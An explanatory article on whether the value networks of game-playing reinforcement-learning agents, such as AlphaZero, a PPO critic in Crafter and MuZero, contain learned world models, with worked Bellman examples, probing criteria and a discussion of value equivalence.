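# Whether a game agent's value estimates show that it has learned a world model

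## Value functions, critics and world models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Many such programs contain a neural network that takes in the current situation, such as a chess position, and outputs a single number that estimates how much reward is still to come. Researchers call this network a value network, or a critic. One of them helped DeepMind's program AlphaZero beat the leading chess, shogi and Go programs of 2017.

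Some researchers think a network cannot predict reward well without having learned how its environment works. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, argue that an effective critic develops an "implicit world model" as a by-product of estimating reward. They look for this model by altering small parts of the game Crafter and recording how the estimate changes. Others suspect that such networks rely on shortcuts, which are cues that predict reward in training but don't cause it. A network with a world model and one that relies on shortcuts could give the same estimates for the positions they usually encounter.

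### States, policies and returns

The *agent* is the program that acts, and the *environment* is everything it acts on. At each step the environment is in some *state* $s$, which in chess includes the placement of the pieces, the side to move and the castling rights. The agent takes an *action* $a$, and the environment returns a new state $s'$ and a number called the *reward* $r$. The agent chooses its actions using a *policy* $\pi$, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state. The *transition function* $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For a chess player facing a fixed opponent, it covers both what a move does to the board and how the opponent is likely to reply.

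The *return* is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Naderi and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward a hundred steps further off counts for about 0.37 as much.

The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The *Q-value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Both depend on the policy as well as the environment, so the same chess position has a different value when a grandmaster plays it out than when a beginner does.

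### The Bellman equation by hand

The value of a state equals the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\big]$$

The inner sum, over next states, is the Q-value of action $a$. The outer sum averages the Q-values, weighting each by how often the policy picks that action.

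Take a game with three states, Opening, Ahead and Behind. A win pays +1, a loss pays −1, and nothing else pays anything.

| State | Action | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | attack | Ahead (probability 0.7) or Behind (0.3) |
| Opening | defend | Ahead (0.5) or Behind (0.5) |
| Ahead | play on | win (0.8) or loss (0.2) |
| Behind | play on | win (0.3) or loss (0.7) |

Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the policy attack half the time and defend half the time. It is easiest to start from the end of the game, where no further reward can come:

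- $V(\text{Ahead}) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$
- $V(\text{Behind}) = 0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-1) = -0.4$
- $Q(\text{Opening, attack}) = 0.9 \times [0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times (-0.4)] = 0.27$
- $Q(\text{Opening, defend}) = 0.9 \times [0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times (-0.4)] = 0.09$
- $V(\text{Opening}) = 0.5 \times 0.27 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.18$

Under the same rules, an agent that always attacks would have an Opening value of 0.27. In games where states can recur, there is no last state to start from, but the method still works. Sutton and Barto note in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, that the equation gives one linear equation per state and that the value function is the only solution to these equations.

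Anyone calculating this sum on paper needs the table of probabilities. Networks do not get their values by calculating the sum, so having the right values does not show that a network contains anything like the table.

### Learning from results and learning from predictions

AlphaZero learns its value estimates from the final results of games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe one network with two outputs, a probability for each move and a value $v$ for the position. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a later study of what the network learns, calls these outputs the "policy head" and "value head". The program plays against itself, and each game ends with a result $z$ of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration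 in Self-Play* (2026) explains that the training procedure waits for the game to finish and then attaches its result, seen from the appropriate player's side, to every position in the game.

Training then adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared error $(z - v)^2$. The average minimises a squared error, so $v$ moves toward the average result of games that passed through the position. In the three-state game, under the half-and-half policy, 60% of games from Opening end in a win and 40% in a loss, and the estimate would settle at 0.2. (The hand calculation gave 0.18 because it discounted by one step. AlphaZero's target has no discount.)

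A single label can mislead, because a winning position for White is labelled −1 if White blunders forty moves later and loses. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, so such errors can average out. But hardly any middle-game position occurs twice, so the averaging has to happen across positions that the network treats as alike. The dispute over world models is about what makes the network treat two positions as alike.

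Waiting for the end of the game is awkward when games run to thousands of steps. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind Naderi and colleagues' agent, trains on short segments of play and lets the critic's own later estimates stand in for whatever comes after. In the simplest version the target for $V(s)$ is $r + \gamma V(s')$, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the state that actually followed. The gap between target and estimate is the *temporal-difference error*:

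$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Suppose the critic's estimates in the three-state game are 0.18 for Opening, 0.6 for Ahead and −0.4 for Behind. A game that moves from Opening to Ahead gives an error of $0.9 \times 0.6 - 0.18 = +0.36$, and one that moves to Behind gives $0.9 \times (-0.4) - 0.18 = -0.54$. Ahead comes up 60% of the time and Behind 40%, so the errors contribute +0.216 and −0.216 on average, and the estimate for Opening doesn't change on average. The critic's estimates now satisfy the Bellman equation, although it never summed over the transition probabilities, because its updates were already weighted by how often each state came up.

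In practice, PPO critics are trained on a blend of short- and long-horizon estimates of the return. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analyse the trade-off for a closely related quantity, the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. An estimate built on the full return is right on average but very noisy, while a one-step estimate is much less noisy but inherits any error in the critic's value estimate for the next state. They mix the one-step, two-step and longer estimates, with a parameter $\lambda$ controlling how fast the weights fall off. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a close reconstruction of the standard code, gives the critic's target as this blended advantage plus the critic's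 old estimate. Setting $\lambda = 1$ makes the target the full return.

Naderi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.8, which puts about two thirds of the weight on estimates that look five steps ahead or fewer. Their training segments were 64 steps long, while the trained agent's median game lasted 632 steps. The end of a typical game can therefore influence estimates near its beginning only through a long chain of intermediate estimates.

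The target contains the next state in neither scheme. AlphaZero's value head receives a position and has to match the game's result. PPO's critic receives the next state as an input one step later, but only to produce a number that the earlier estimate has to match. Neither loss penalizes a network for being unable to produce the next position from the current one. AlphaZero's policy head has to match the moves that the program's search prefers, but the software deletes illegal moves from the output, so the network need not learn which moves are legal.

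In a small enough game, an agent can learn accurate values without a model. For noughts and crosses, it can keep a table with an entry for every position, play many games against a fixed opponent, and after each move shift the earlier position's entry slightly toward the later one's. With suitable step sizes, the entries converge on the true chances of winning. Positions that set a trap two moves deep end up with high entries, even though the table doesn't record what any move does.

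Chess has far too many positions for a table to list a value for each, so a chess network has to generalise to positions it wasn't trained on. This is the best reason to expect it to learn more than stored values. It could generalise by learning the rules of the game, which are compact and hold in every position, but it could also use shortcuts, which are compact too and work as long as the correlations behind them last.

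### Two senses of "world model"

Reinforcement learning distinguishes *model-based* agents, which use a model of the environment to consider possible futures before they act, from *model-free* agents, which learn values or a policy from experience without one. AlphaZero is model-based, but its designers supplied the model by giving it the exact rules of each game. Its search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses those rules to simulate 800 continuations per move during training, and the value head scores the positions that the search reaches. If AlphaZero avoids a trap six moves deep, the search may be the reason, so a test of the value head has to use its output with the search turned off.

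PPO is model-free, and its code does not simulate future states. After training, the policy alone picks the actions, so a finding about the critic does not necessarily apply to the agent's choices.

These labels describe an agent's algorithm. What training has produced in the weights is a separate empirical question, and the two may not match. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) argue that some model-free agents do encode an accurate model of their environment, provided they have trained on enough different goals.

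The term "world model" is also loosely defined. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of work on robots, calls its definition unsettled, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds two partly overlapping uses in the literature. Some work uses the term mainly for an understanding of the present state, and other work uses it for a predictor of what comes next. *Physical AI* (2026) treats these as two aspects of one thing and gives the example of a cup, which has a shape and a position now and will spill if tilted.

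A network can represent the current state of a game without representing how actions change it. For example, a chess network might have internal activations that register whether White's king is in check. This is a world model only in the weaker sense, a representation of the current state, and it doesn't show whether the network also represents where the king can go next. In the strict sense, a world model approximates the transition function, which takes a state and an action and gives the next state or the probabilities of the possible next states. This is close to the definition that the robotics survey attributes to Hafner and colleagues, who treat prediction conditional on actions as the core feature. The unqualified term "world model" is best kept for the strict sense, because only that sense supports the claim that a network has learned how the game works.

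Even a good predictor may cover only part of the transition function. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) separates counterfactual world modelling from prediction that depends on the agent's own policy. A chess agent that never gives up its queen could predict the course of its own games very well but predict very badly what follows a queen sacrifice. Value functions depend on the policy by definition, because $V^\pi$ averages only over what $\pi$ does. Q-values cover slightly more, because they allow any first action and follow the policy only after that.

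### Foresight or a familiar pattern

Suppose a chess network rates a position at +0.3 for White. White makes a quiet pawn move, the rating falls to −0.2, and White loses thirty moves later. The network may have lowered its rating because it predicted how White would lose, or because the position matched a pattern that usually precedes losing.

Foresight would require some internal computation that follows the consequences: the pawn no longer guards a square, a knight moves there, the king's defences give way. Recognition can take much less computation, and chess engines relied on it for decades. The 2016 version of Stockfish, as Silver and colleagues describe it, scored a position with a weighted sum of handmade features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Such a score can drop when the pawns in front of the king are loosened, even though the formula doesn't work out any moves.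 A separate search looked ahead, and programmers considered the raw score accurate only in "quiet" positions, those with no captures or checks pending.

The early fall in value doesn't show whether the agent foresees the loss or recognizes a familiar pattern. In the three-state game, the value drops from 0.18 to −0.4 on arrival in Behind, before anyone has lost, but a table with one stored number per state would reproduce that drop exactly. Any accurate estimate falls when the average result gets worse, even if the loss is still far off. Distinguishing foresight from recognition requires positions where the familiar pattern and the rules imply different values, such as one where a king's pawn shield is broken but the opponent has no piece left that could exploit it.

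## Deciding what claim is being tested

Suppose a chess network correctly rates an exposed king as safe. This suggests that the rating depends on a combination of features, but it doesn't show that the network works out the opponent's moves. Researchers could report either finding as evidence of a "world model". The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that papers can report strong progress under one meaning of the term and still be impossible to compare under another.

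The word "implicit" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings here. For Naderi and colleagues, an implicit model still predicts the future. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses the word for knowledge held in learned representations rather than in an explicit model of the dynamics. A critic could therefore meet the tutorial's definition without containing a transition function.

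### Six claims

Someone who says that a value network has a world model could mean any of six things. The table puts the weakest first.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence needed | Rival explanation left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The values are right on familiar states | Estimates that match actual returns in new games under the same policy | Stored values or shortcuts |
| Rule sensitivity | The values respond to combinations of features as the rules require | State edits that give the expected ordering | A learned pattern that happens to cover the combination |
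| Decodability | A probe can read facts about the state or the future from the activations | A probe that beats the same kind of probe on the raw input | The probe, not the network, worked out the fact, or the network never uses it |
| Use | The output depends on those facts | Changes to the activations that move the value as the fact would | The change disturbed something else, or the fact is only a cue |
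| Recoverability | One can compute the transition function from the values | An algorithm that does so, checked against the real rules | The information is there but the network doesn't use it |
| Simulation | The network itself works through moves | Activations that represent successive future positions and affect the value | A direct association between position and outcome |

The order roughly follows how hard each claim is to establish, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. For example, a stored table of exact Q-values for enough different goals would satisfy recoverability, although it has no activations to probe and simulates nothing.

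A model can be highly accurate for reasons unrelated to the game's rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example from sequence prediction. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until no space remains. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full. Value estimates can also be accurate without reflecting knowledge of the game. Naderi and colleagues' critic gives estimates near zero for most of the later part of a game, when little reward remains. If those estimates are about right, a network that always output zero there would usually be close too, even if it could not detect diamonds.

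State edits test rule sensitivity more directly than they test any other claim. In Crafter, the agent can mine a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues reason that a critic that had learned only correlations would raise its estimate whenever a diamond appeared, while one that had learned the rule would raise it only if the agent also had the pickaxe. But a critic could also have learned that reward correlates with the diamond and pickaxe together. For example, it could start at 0.10, add 0.90 if both are present, and subtract 0.05 for the pickaxe. It would then value the pair at 0.95 and every other combination at 0.10 or less. This critic would capture when the reward is available, which is part of the rule, but it would contain no information about how mining changes the map or the inventory.

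Some expected orderings are too easy to satisfy. Naderi and colleagues require the state with both items to have a higher value than the three states that lack one or both. A critic that simply added 0.3 for a diamond and 0.3 for a pickaxe would pass, with values of 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, although it treats the two items as unrelated. To exclude it, one has to check that the diamond adds more when the agent has the pickaxe:

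$$\big[V(\text{diamond, pickaxe}) - V(\text{pickaxe only})\big] - \big[V(\text{diamond only}) - V(\text{neither})\big] > 0$$

The additive critic scores 0 on this measure, and the critic that responds to the pair scores 0.90. The ordering alone doesn't rule out the additive explanation, but Naderi and colleagues also found that extra inventory usually lowers the estimate, which makes that explanation less likely in Crafter.

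A world model can't currently be recovered from a critic like theirs. Letcher and colleagues' algorithm starts from Q-values, and they say it doesn't cover agents that don't learn them. A PPO critic outputs only state values, which average over actions. In the three-state game of the previous section, a value of 0.18 for Opening fits the true rules, where attacking leads to Ahead 70% of the time and defending 50%. It fits equally well if both actions lead there 60% of the time, so we can't tell from the value alone whether attacking is better than defending.

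To show that an agent is running a simulation, researchers have to find the intermediate steps. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, report such evidence for an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They found plans in the agent's activations and changed its behaviour by intervening on them.

### Criteria for a model inside the network

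Decodability and use need tighter definitions, because a flexible enough probe can find almost anything. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a set of criteria based on probing. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the network's input is a camera image, and the candidate world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. In symbols, the network contains the model if

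$$\varphi(w) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)$$

where $w$ is the state of the world, $\alpha$ turns it into the network's input, $f_1$ stands for the layers up to the activations under study, $g$ is the probe, and $\varphi$ reduces the world to the simplified description. In practice the two sides only have to match approximately.

The first criterion is a *simple mapping*. Both $g$ and $\varphi$ must come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance. For $g$, these are usually linear functions, which are weighted sums of the activations. Without this restriction, $g$ could perform the whole computation itself.

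A value network that receives the full game state as symbols meets this criterion almost automatically. If one entry of the input records whether White's queen is on d1, a weighted sum of the input can give the queen's position, and a weighted sum of the activations in early layers probably can too. Recovering the position this way would not show what the network had learned from training.

Li and colleagues therefore add that the model must be *learned*, meaning that no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. This removes most of the obvious targets in a symbolic game: where the pieces are, how much material each side has, whether the agent owns a pickaxe. Even "this square holds a diamond and the agent has a pickaxe" fails if the probe may apply a threshold, since it can add the two entries and check whether the total reaches two. (This is an objection to probing for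 the combination. A state edit, which looks at the output, can still show that the critic's value depends on it.)

The criterion is a stronger test when the input doesn't show the state directly. Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of Othello moves, never receives the board, so it has to infer which discs have changed colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how well a linear decoder could recover the board using only where players had placed discs, ignoring all the flips. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this baseline scored 0.76 when each square was labelled black, white or empty, and 0.80 when it was labelled mine, theirs or empty. Without the baseline, a probe score of 0.76 might have been taken as evidence that the model had learned the board. With the black-and-white labels, disc placement explained what a linear probe could decode from the activations. With the mine-and-theirs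 labels, a probe on the activations scored about 0.18 above the baseline, which is most of what the flips contribute. The same board probe on AlphaZero's value head would establish very little, because the value head receives the position.

Some facts about a fully visible state can still count as learned. Whether White's king is in check depends on which pieces attack along which lines and whether anything blocks them, and no weighted sum of piece positions gives the answer. For a simpler example in Crafter, suppose the input lists separately which way the agent faces and what each neighbouring square holds. An agent with an iron pickaxe faces north or west, and a single diamond lies to its north or west. It can mine the diamond only if it is facing it. Across these four cases, each direction and each diamond position appears once when mining works and once when it doesn't, so no weighted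 sum of the input entries can separate the two outcomes. If a linear probe can recover this fact from the critic's activations, the layers in between have combined the entries.

The combining may not be a result of training, though. A wide layer with random weights also mixes its inputs, and a linear probe can use some of the mixtures. Li and colleagues suggest a control that replaces the trained layers with a random function. If training did the combining, the probe should do clearly better on the trained network than on the control.

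The fact must also be *emergent*, meaning that no simple function can read it from the network's output. Piece positions and tactical threats pass easily because a value network outputs only one number, but facts about future reward don't. A probe that predicts whether White will win is largely recovering the value estimate. Late in a Crafter game, the agent has usually collected nearly everything except the diamond, so knowing that it will soon collect a diamond is nearly the same as knowing that its value estimate is high.

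For a value network with symbolic input, the two criteria leave a fairly narrow range of targets. Simple facts about the present are already in the input, and facts about coming reward are in the output. The remaining targets are facts that take some computation and aren't themselves reward, such as whether a piece is trapped or where the agent will be in five moves. Predictions of the agent's future position still need to be compared with predictions made from the raw input, because an agent that behaves regularly is predictable from that input.

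To be *causal*, the model has to affect the output. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment, in which researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether the review was positive. The network wrote negative text when they held the neuron at 0 and positive text when they held it at 1. This test is weaker for a value network, because the output can only go up or down and an arbitrary disturbance will often move it in the predicted direction. A more demanding test is whether strengthening the internal signal for a pickaxe raises the value when a diamond is within reach but not when there is none. Editing the input instead of the activations shows that the value depends on the pickaxe, but not which activations carry that information.

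Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that using interventions to establish a world model risks circularity, because requiring an agent to respond sensibly when researchers alter its representations comes close to assuming the causal model they set out to find. This objection is strongest when an intervention fails, since a network could represent a fact accurately and still respond badly to activations that no real input produces. It is much less persuasive when a specific prediction made in advance comes true.

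Li and colleagues accept world models that explain only part of the output. They call a world model *causally complete* if it fully determines the output, which they think is realistic only for small synthetic tasks. A *local* world model operates only in some contexts. For example, a critic could represent threats to the king accurately in endgames but rely on material count everywhere else.

### Definitions based on rules and on behaviour

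A network could meet all of these criteria and still have only a representation of the current state, because Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. Richens and colleagues use the strict sense of the term. They require the approximation $\hat{P}$ to stay within a fixed error of the true transition function,

$$|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)| \le \epsilon$$

and they compute $\hat{P}$ from the agent's choices without looking at activations. They are explicit that their result proves the model's existence in the policy and not its use.

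The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same program. Li and colleagues describe a program that predicts every next board in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They think it is unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, its predictions would count as a world model with zero error. Which definition is preferable depends on what one wants to know. The transition-function definition is enough for extracting usable rules from an agent. But how a network stores the rules also matters for predicting how it will behave on unfamiliar positions, because a table has no entry for a position it has never stored.

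Vafa and colleagues define a world model by behaviour. Their tests apply to programs that generate sequences, such as routes or game moves. If two sequences lead to the same state, the program should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, the continuations it accepts should reflect the difference. They trained language models on Manhattan taxi routes. The model trained on shortest paths proposed a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and a probe identified the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, the model treated them alike only about 10% of the time. When the researchers gave each turn a 1% chance of being swapped for a random legal one, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

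This is a strong warning against accepting accuracy and a good probe as sufficient, but the tests carry over poorly to value networks. A network that receives the position gets the same input however the players reached it, so it passes the same-state test automatically. Two different positions can also have the same correct value, so failing to tell them apart isn't a mistake. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses another behavioural standard, soundness, which requires a model to produce only valid continuations, but a value network produces no continuations to check.

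None of these definitions defines understanding. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) borrow a thought experiment about a computer made of dominoes that tests whether 641 is prime. A perfect model of falling dominoes predicts that a certain domino will stay up but leaves out the reason, that 641 is prime. Conversely, a value network might respond reliably to an abstract property, such as an endgame being lost, without any way to predict the next move.

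### The debate over implicit models

Researchers disagree about whether agents that perform well without an explicit model acquire one anyway. The best argument that they do is that an agent with one goal can rely on habits, but an agent that chooses well across many long-term goals must act differently depending on how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Richens and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently capable agents of this kind, the policy approximately determines the transition function. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random.

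That argument doesn't apply to most game critics. Crafter has 22 achievements, but the agent is never given one as a goal, and the critic estimates a single return that adds them all up. The case for a world model in such a critic is that it needs to generalise, as in Crafter, where every game has a new map. That case is much weaker than a proof that a model must exist.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the classic argument that models are unnecessary. His *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) describes mobile robots that operated unsupervised in ordinary offices. Their control systems consisted of parallel parts, each connecting perception directly to action, with no central description of the office. Richens and colleagues summarise the underlying idea as the world being its own best model. A robot that can look again has little need to predict where a chair will be, and it can't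 act on an outdated prediction. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that model-free agents avoid "model bias", the errors that come from planning with an inaccurate model. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, thought Brooks's approach promising even for fully intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones.

Brooks's argument fits the training of critics surprisingly well, because the environment supplies every next state. It fits a trained critic less easily, because the critic has to give its estimate before the environment responds. Still, the estimate need only preserve distinctions that affect the return. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar pragmatist view, in which a good representation captures the differences that matter for a system's goals. Its example is a hunting tiger, which needs to know where its prey is but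 doesn't need to simulate the prey's particles. Brooks objected to the expectation that an agent needs an objective model with a separate, tracked entry for every object, but he didn't reject every kind of representation. A historical study also titled *Intelligence without Representation* quotes his later complaint that his critics often thought he did.

A third group expects to find shortcuts. During training, a cue and the cause it accompanies predict reward equally well, so the loss does not favour the cause, and the cue may be easier to compute. In the Atari game Pong, for example, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents use this paddle to judge the ball's height. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence the agent,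 mark the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would conclude that the agent is following the game as it should. Blüml and colleagues conclude that only changing the game can expose such a shortcut, and they found that scores dropped sharply even when the changes made games simpler.

Many shortcuts together can also make a system highly competent. According to an article in Quanta Magazine, a language model with trillions of parameters has room for enough heuristics to give nearly perfect directions in Manhattan, and the advantage of a coherent map is robustness. High scores are therefore weaker evidence of a world model. Evidence from altered games is also limited, because it mostly concerns how well agents act. An agent could play badly in a changed game because its policy fails, even if its critic still ranks the positions correctly.

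A single network can also combine elements of a world model with heuristics. Li and colleagues cite work that found an internal representation of the board in the Othello network, along with various brittle heuristics that also shaped its predictions. Similarly, a critic's values may follow the game's rules for diamonds but only a crude count of inventory for everything else. Researchers therefore need to state which rule a test result concerns and which states it covers.

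## Why different rules can produce the same values

Even if a value network makes no mistakes, its values may not determine the rules of the game. Letcher and colleagues point out that in a maze where the only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, a square $d$ steps from the exit has the value $\gamma^d$ if the agent always takes the shortest route. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, every square four steps away is worth about 0.66.

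Suppose there are two such squares, one in the north of the maze and one in the south, and the agent stands five steps from the exit. Pressing "up" takes it to the northern square, so the Q-value of "up" is $0.9 \times 0.66 = 0.59$. If "up" took it to the southern square instead, the Q-value would still be 0.59. We can tell from the Q-value that the action brings the agent one step closer to the exit, but not which square it lands on. More accurate values wouldn't help, because these are already exact.

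### Three next states and two equations

Chance adds a further ambiguity. Suppose an action can lead to three states worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the action's value is 0.5. (To keep the numbers simple, there is no immediate reward and no discount.) If the three probabilities are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, we know two things about them:

$$p_1 + p_2 + p_3 = 1 \qquad\qquad p_1 + 0.5\,p_2 = 0.5$$

Two equations can't fix three unknowns. Any rule with $p_1 = p_3 = t$ and $p_2 = 1 - 2t$ fits, for $t$ anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Here are three of them:

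| Rule | Chance of the state worth 1 | Chance of the state worth 0.5 | Chance of the state worth 0 | Action's value | Value if only the middle state paid 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure move | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mixture | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Even chance | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent trained on the original reward does not need to distinguish between these rules, but the last column shows that the difference would matter a great deal under another reward.

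An action with $n$ possible next states has $n - 1$ free probabilities, but its Q-value gives only one equation. That equation determines the probabilities when $n$ is 2 and the two states have different values. In the earlier game with the states Opening, Ahead and Behind, attacking had a Q-value of 0.27, which is 0.3 before discounting. If we know that only Ahead (0.6) and Behind (−0.4) can follow, the chance of Ahead must be $(0.3 + 0.4)/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.7$, which is the true probability. With a third possible next state, different sets of probabilities can produce the same Q-value.

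It also helps to know that the game involves no chance. In the table, only the sure move would then fit. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, turns this into a method. With no randomness, the Bellman equation rearranges to

$$V(s') = \frac{Q(s,a) - r}{\gamma}$$

so one can calculate the next state's value and look up which state has it. This requires knowing the reward and the discount factor, and every state must have a different value. Some error is tolerable: with $\gamma = 0.99$, the method still works if the estimates are off by less than about a quarter of the smallest gap between two states' values. If several states share the value, the method gives a list of candidates. In the maze, that list contains every square at the right distance from the exit, although one could shorten it by keeping only squares near the agent.

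Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite game without chance, almost every possible reward function gives all states different values. But the exceptions include reward functions that people use, such as one that gives a single reward for reaching a goal. Under perfect play and without discounting, a chess position has one of only three values (win, draw or loss), so an enormous number of positions would share each value. With imperfect players, the values would vary more, but there are so many positions that many values would differ by less than any real network's error.

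### What a state-value critic leaves out

A PPO critic supplies even less information, because its state values don't separate the effects of different actions. They depend on the transition function only through its average over the policy's actions:

$$P^\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$$

If the policy picks two actions equally often, swapping their effects would leave every state value the same. An action that the policy never takes doesn't contribute to the state values, so it could have any effect without changing them.

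In a game with three states and two actions, the six state-action pairs have two free transition probabilities each, for 12 unknowns in total. A full set of Q-values gives six equations, and a full set of state values gives three. Both leave fewer equations than unknowns, and the shortfall grows with the number of actions. Altering the game state and reading the new value doesn't add equations, because the count already assumes we know the correct value of every state.

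Because different rules can produce the same values, a critic's correct values can't prove that it has learned a world model. This ambiguity isn't evidence that it lacks one either, because its weights could contain a detailed transition function that can't be identified from its outputs.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define this kind of ambiguity precisely. They start from the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, but allow any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state:

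$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma v(s')\,\big]$$

Two models of a game are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if this update gives the same result under both models for every policy and function in those sets. In the table above, the sure move and the even chance are equivalent for the function that assigns 1, 0.5 and 0 to the three states, but not for the function that assigns 0, 1 and 0.

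Adding policies or functions can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it. A function that doubles the original values and adds 3 doesn't shrink the set, because the results (5, 4 and 3) average 4 under every rule in the table. A function that squares the original values does, because the results (1, 0.25 and 0) average 0.25 under the sure move and 0.5 under the even chance. A critic that also estimated the average squared value of the next state could therefore distinguish these two rules, but an ordinary critic estimates only the average value.

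Grimm and colleagues also work out how fast the set shrinks. With $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the equivalent models have at most

$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\big)$$

free dimensions, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions. For three states and two actions, one policy and one function leave at most 15. (The count in the previous subsection leaves nine, because it also uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1.) Two policies and three functions leave none, and only the true model remains. Reaching this point takes as many independent policies as there are actions and as many independent functions as there are states. With fewer policies than actions, no number of functions is enough, because some effects of the actions never show up separately.

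However, an agent can't choose these functions freely, because it learns value functions, which depend on the reward. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) therefore study models that only have to give every policy in a set its correct value function. Several models can meet this condition even if the set contains every policy. In that case, they all lead to optimal play in the real game, so using an incorrect one doesn't reduce the reward a planner can obtain.

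Exact Q-values for a single reward may not determine a game's rules, even if they are known for every policy and every discount factor. Letcher and colleagues construct games with this ambiguity for any number of states from four upwards. The additional equations needed to identify the rules have to come from Q-values for other rewards.

### What MuZero's model gets right

DeepMind's program MuZero is a practical example of a model trained only to predict values and related quantities. Unlike AlphaZero, it has to learn a substitute for the rules. One network turns the current observation into a *hidden state*, a list of numbers. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A third network predicts a value and a policy from each hidden state. During training, MuZero runs the dynamics network forward for a few steps along moves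 it actually played, and the loss penalises errors in the predicted rewards, values and policies.

MuZero's loss does not compare a predicted hidden state with the position that actually followed. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the agent can make up whatever internal rules help it plan best. Grimm and colleagues later showed that, under mild assumptions, reducing this loss also reduces an error measure for proper value equivalence.

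MuZero is a more favourable case for a world model than a PPO critic is, because its search relies on a built-in component that predicts what follows from an action.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how well MuZero's learned model works in three games without chance: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents for each of the first two games. To measure the error, they compared the model's prediction for a sequence of actions with the total discounted reward those actions earned in the real game. During training, the model had predicted ten steps ahead in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout.

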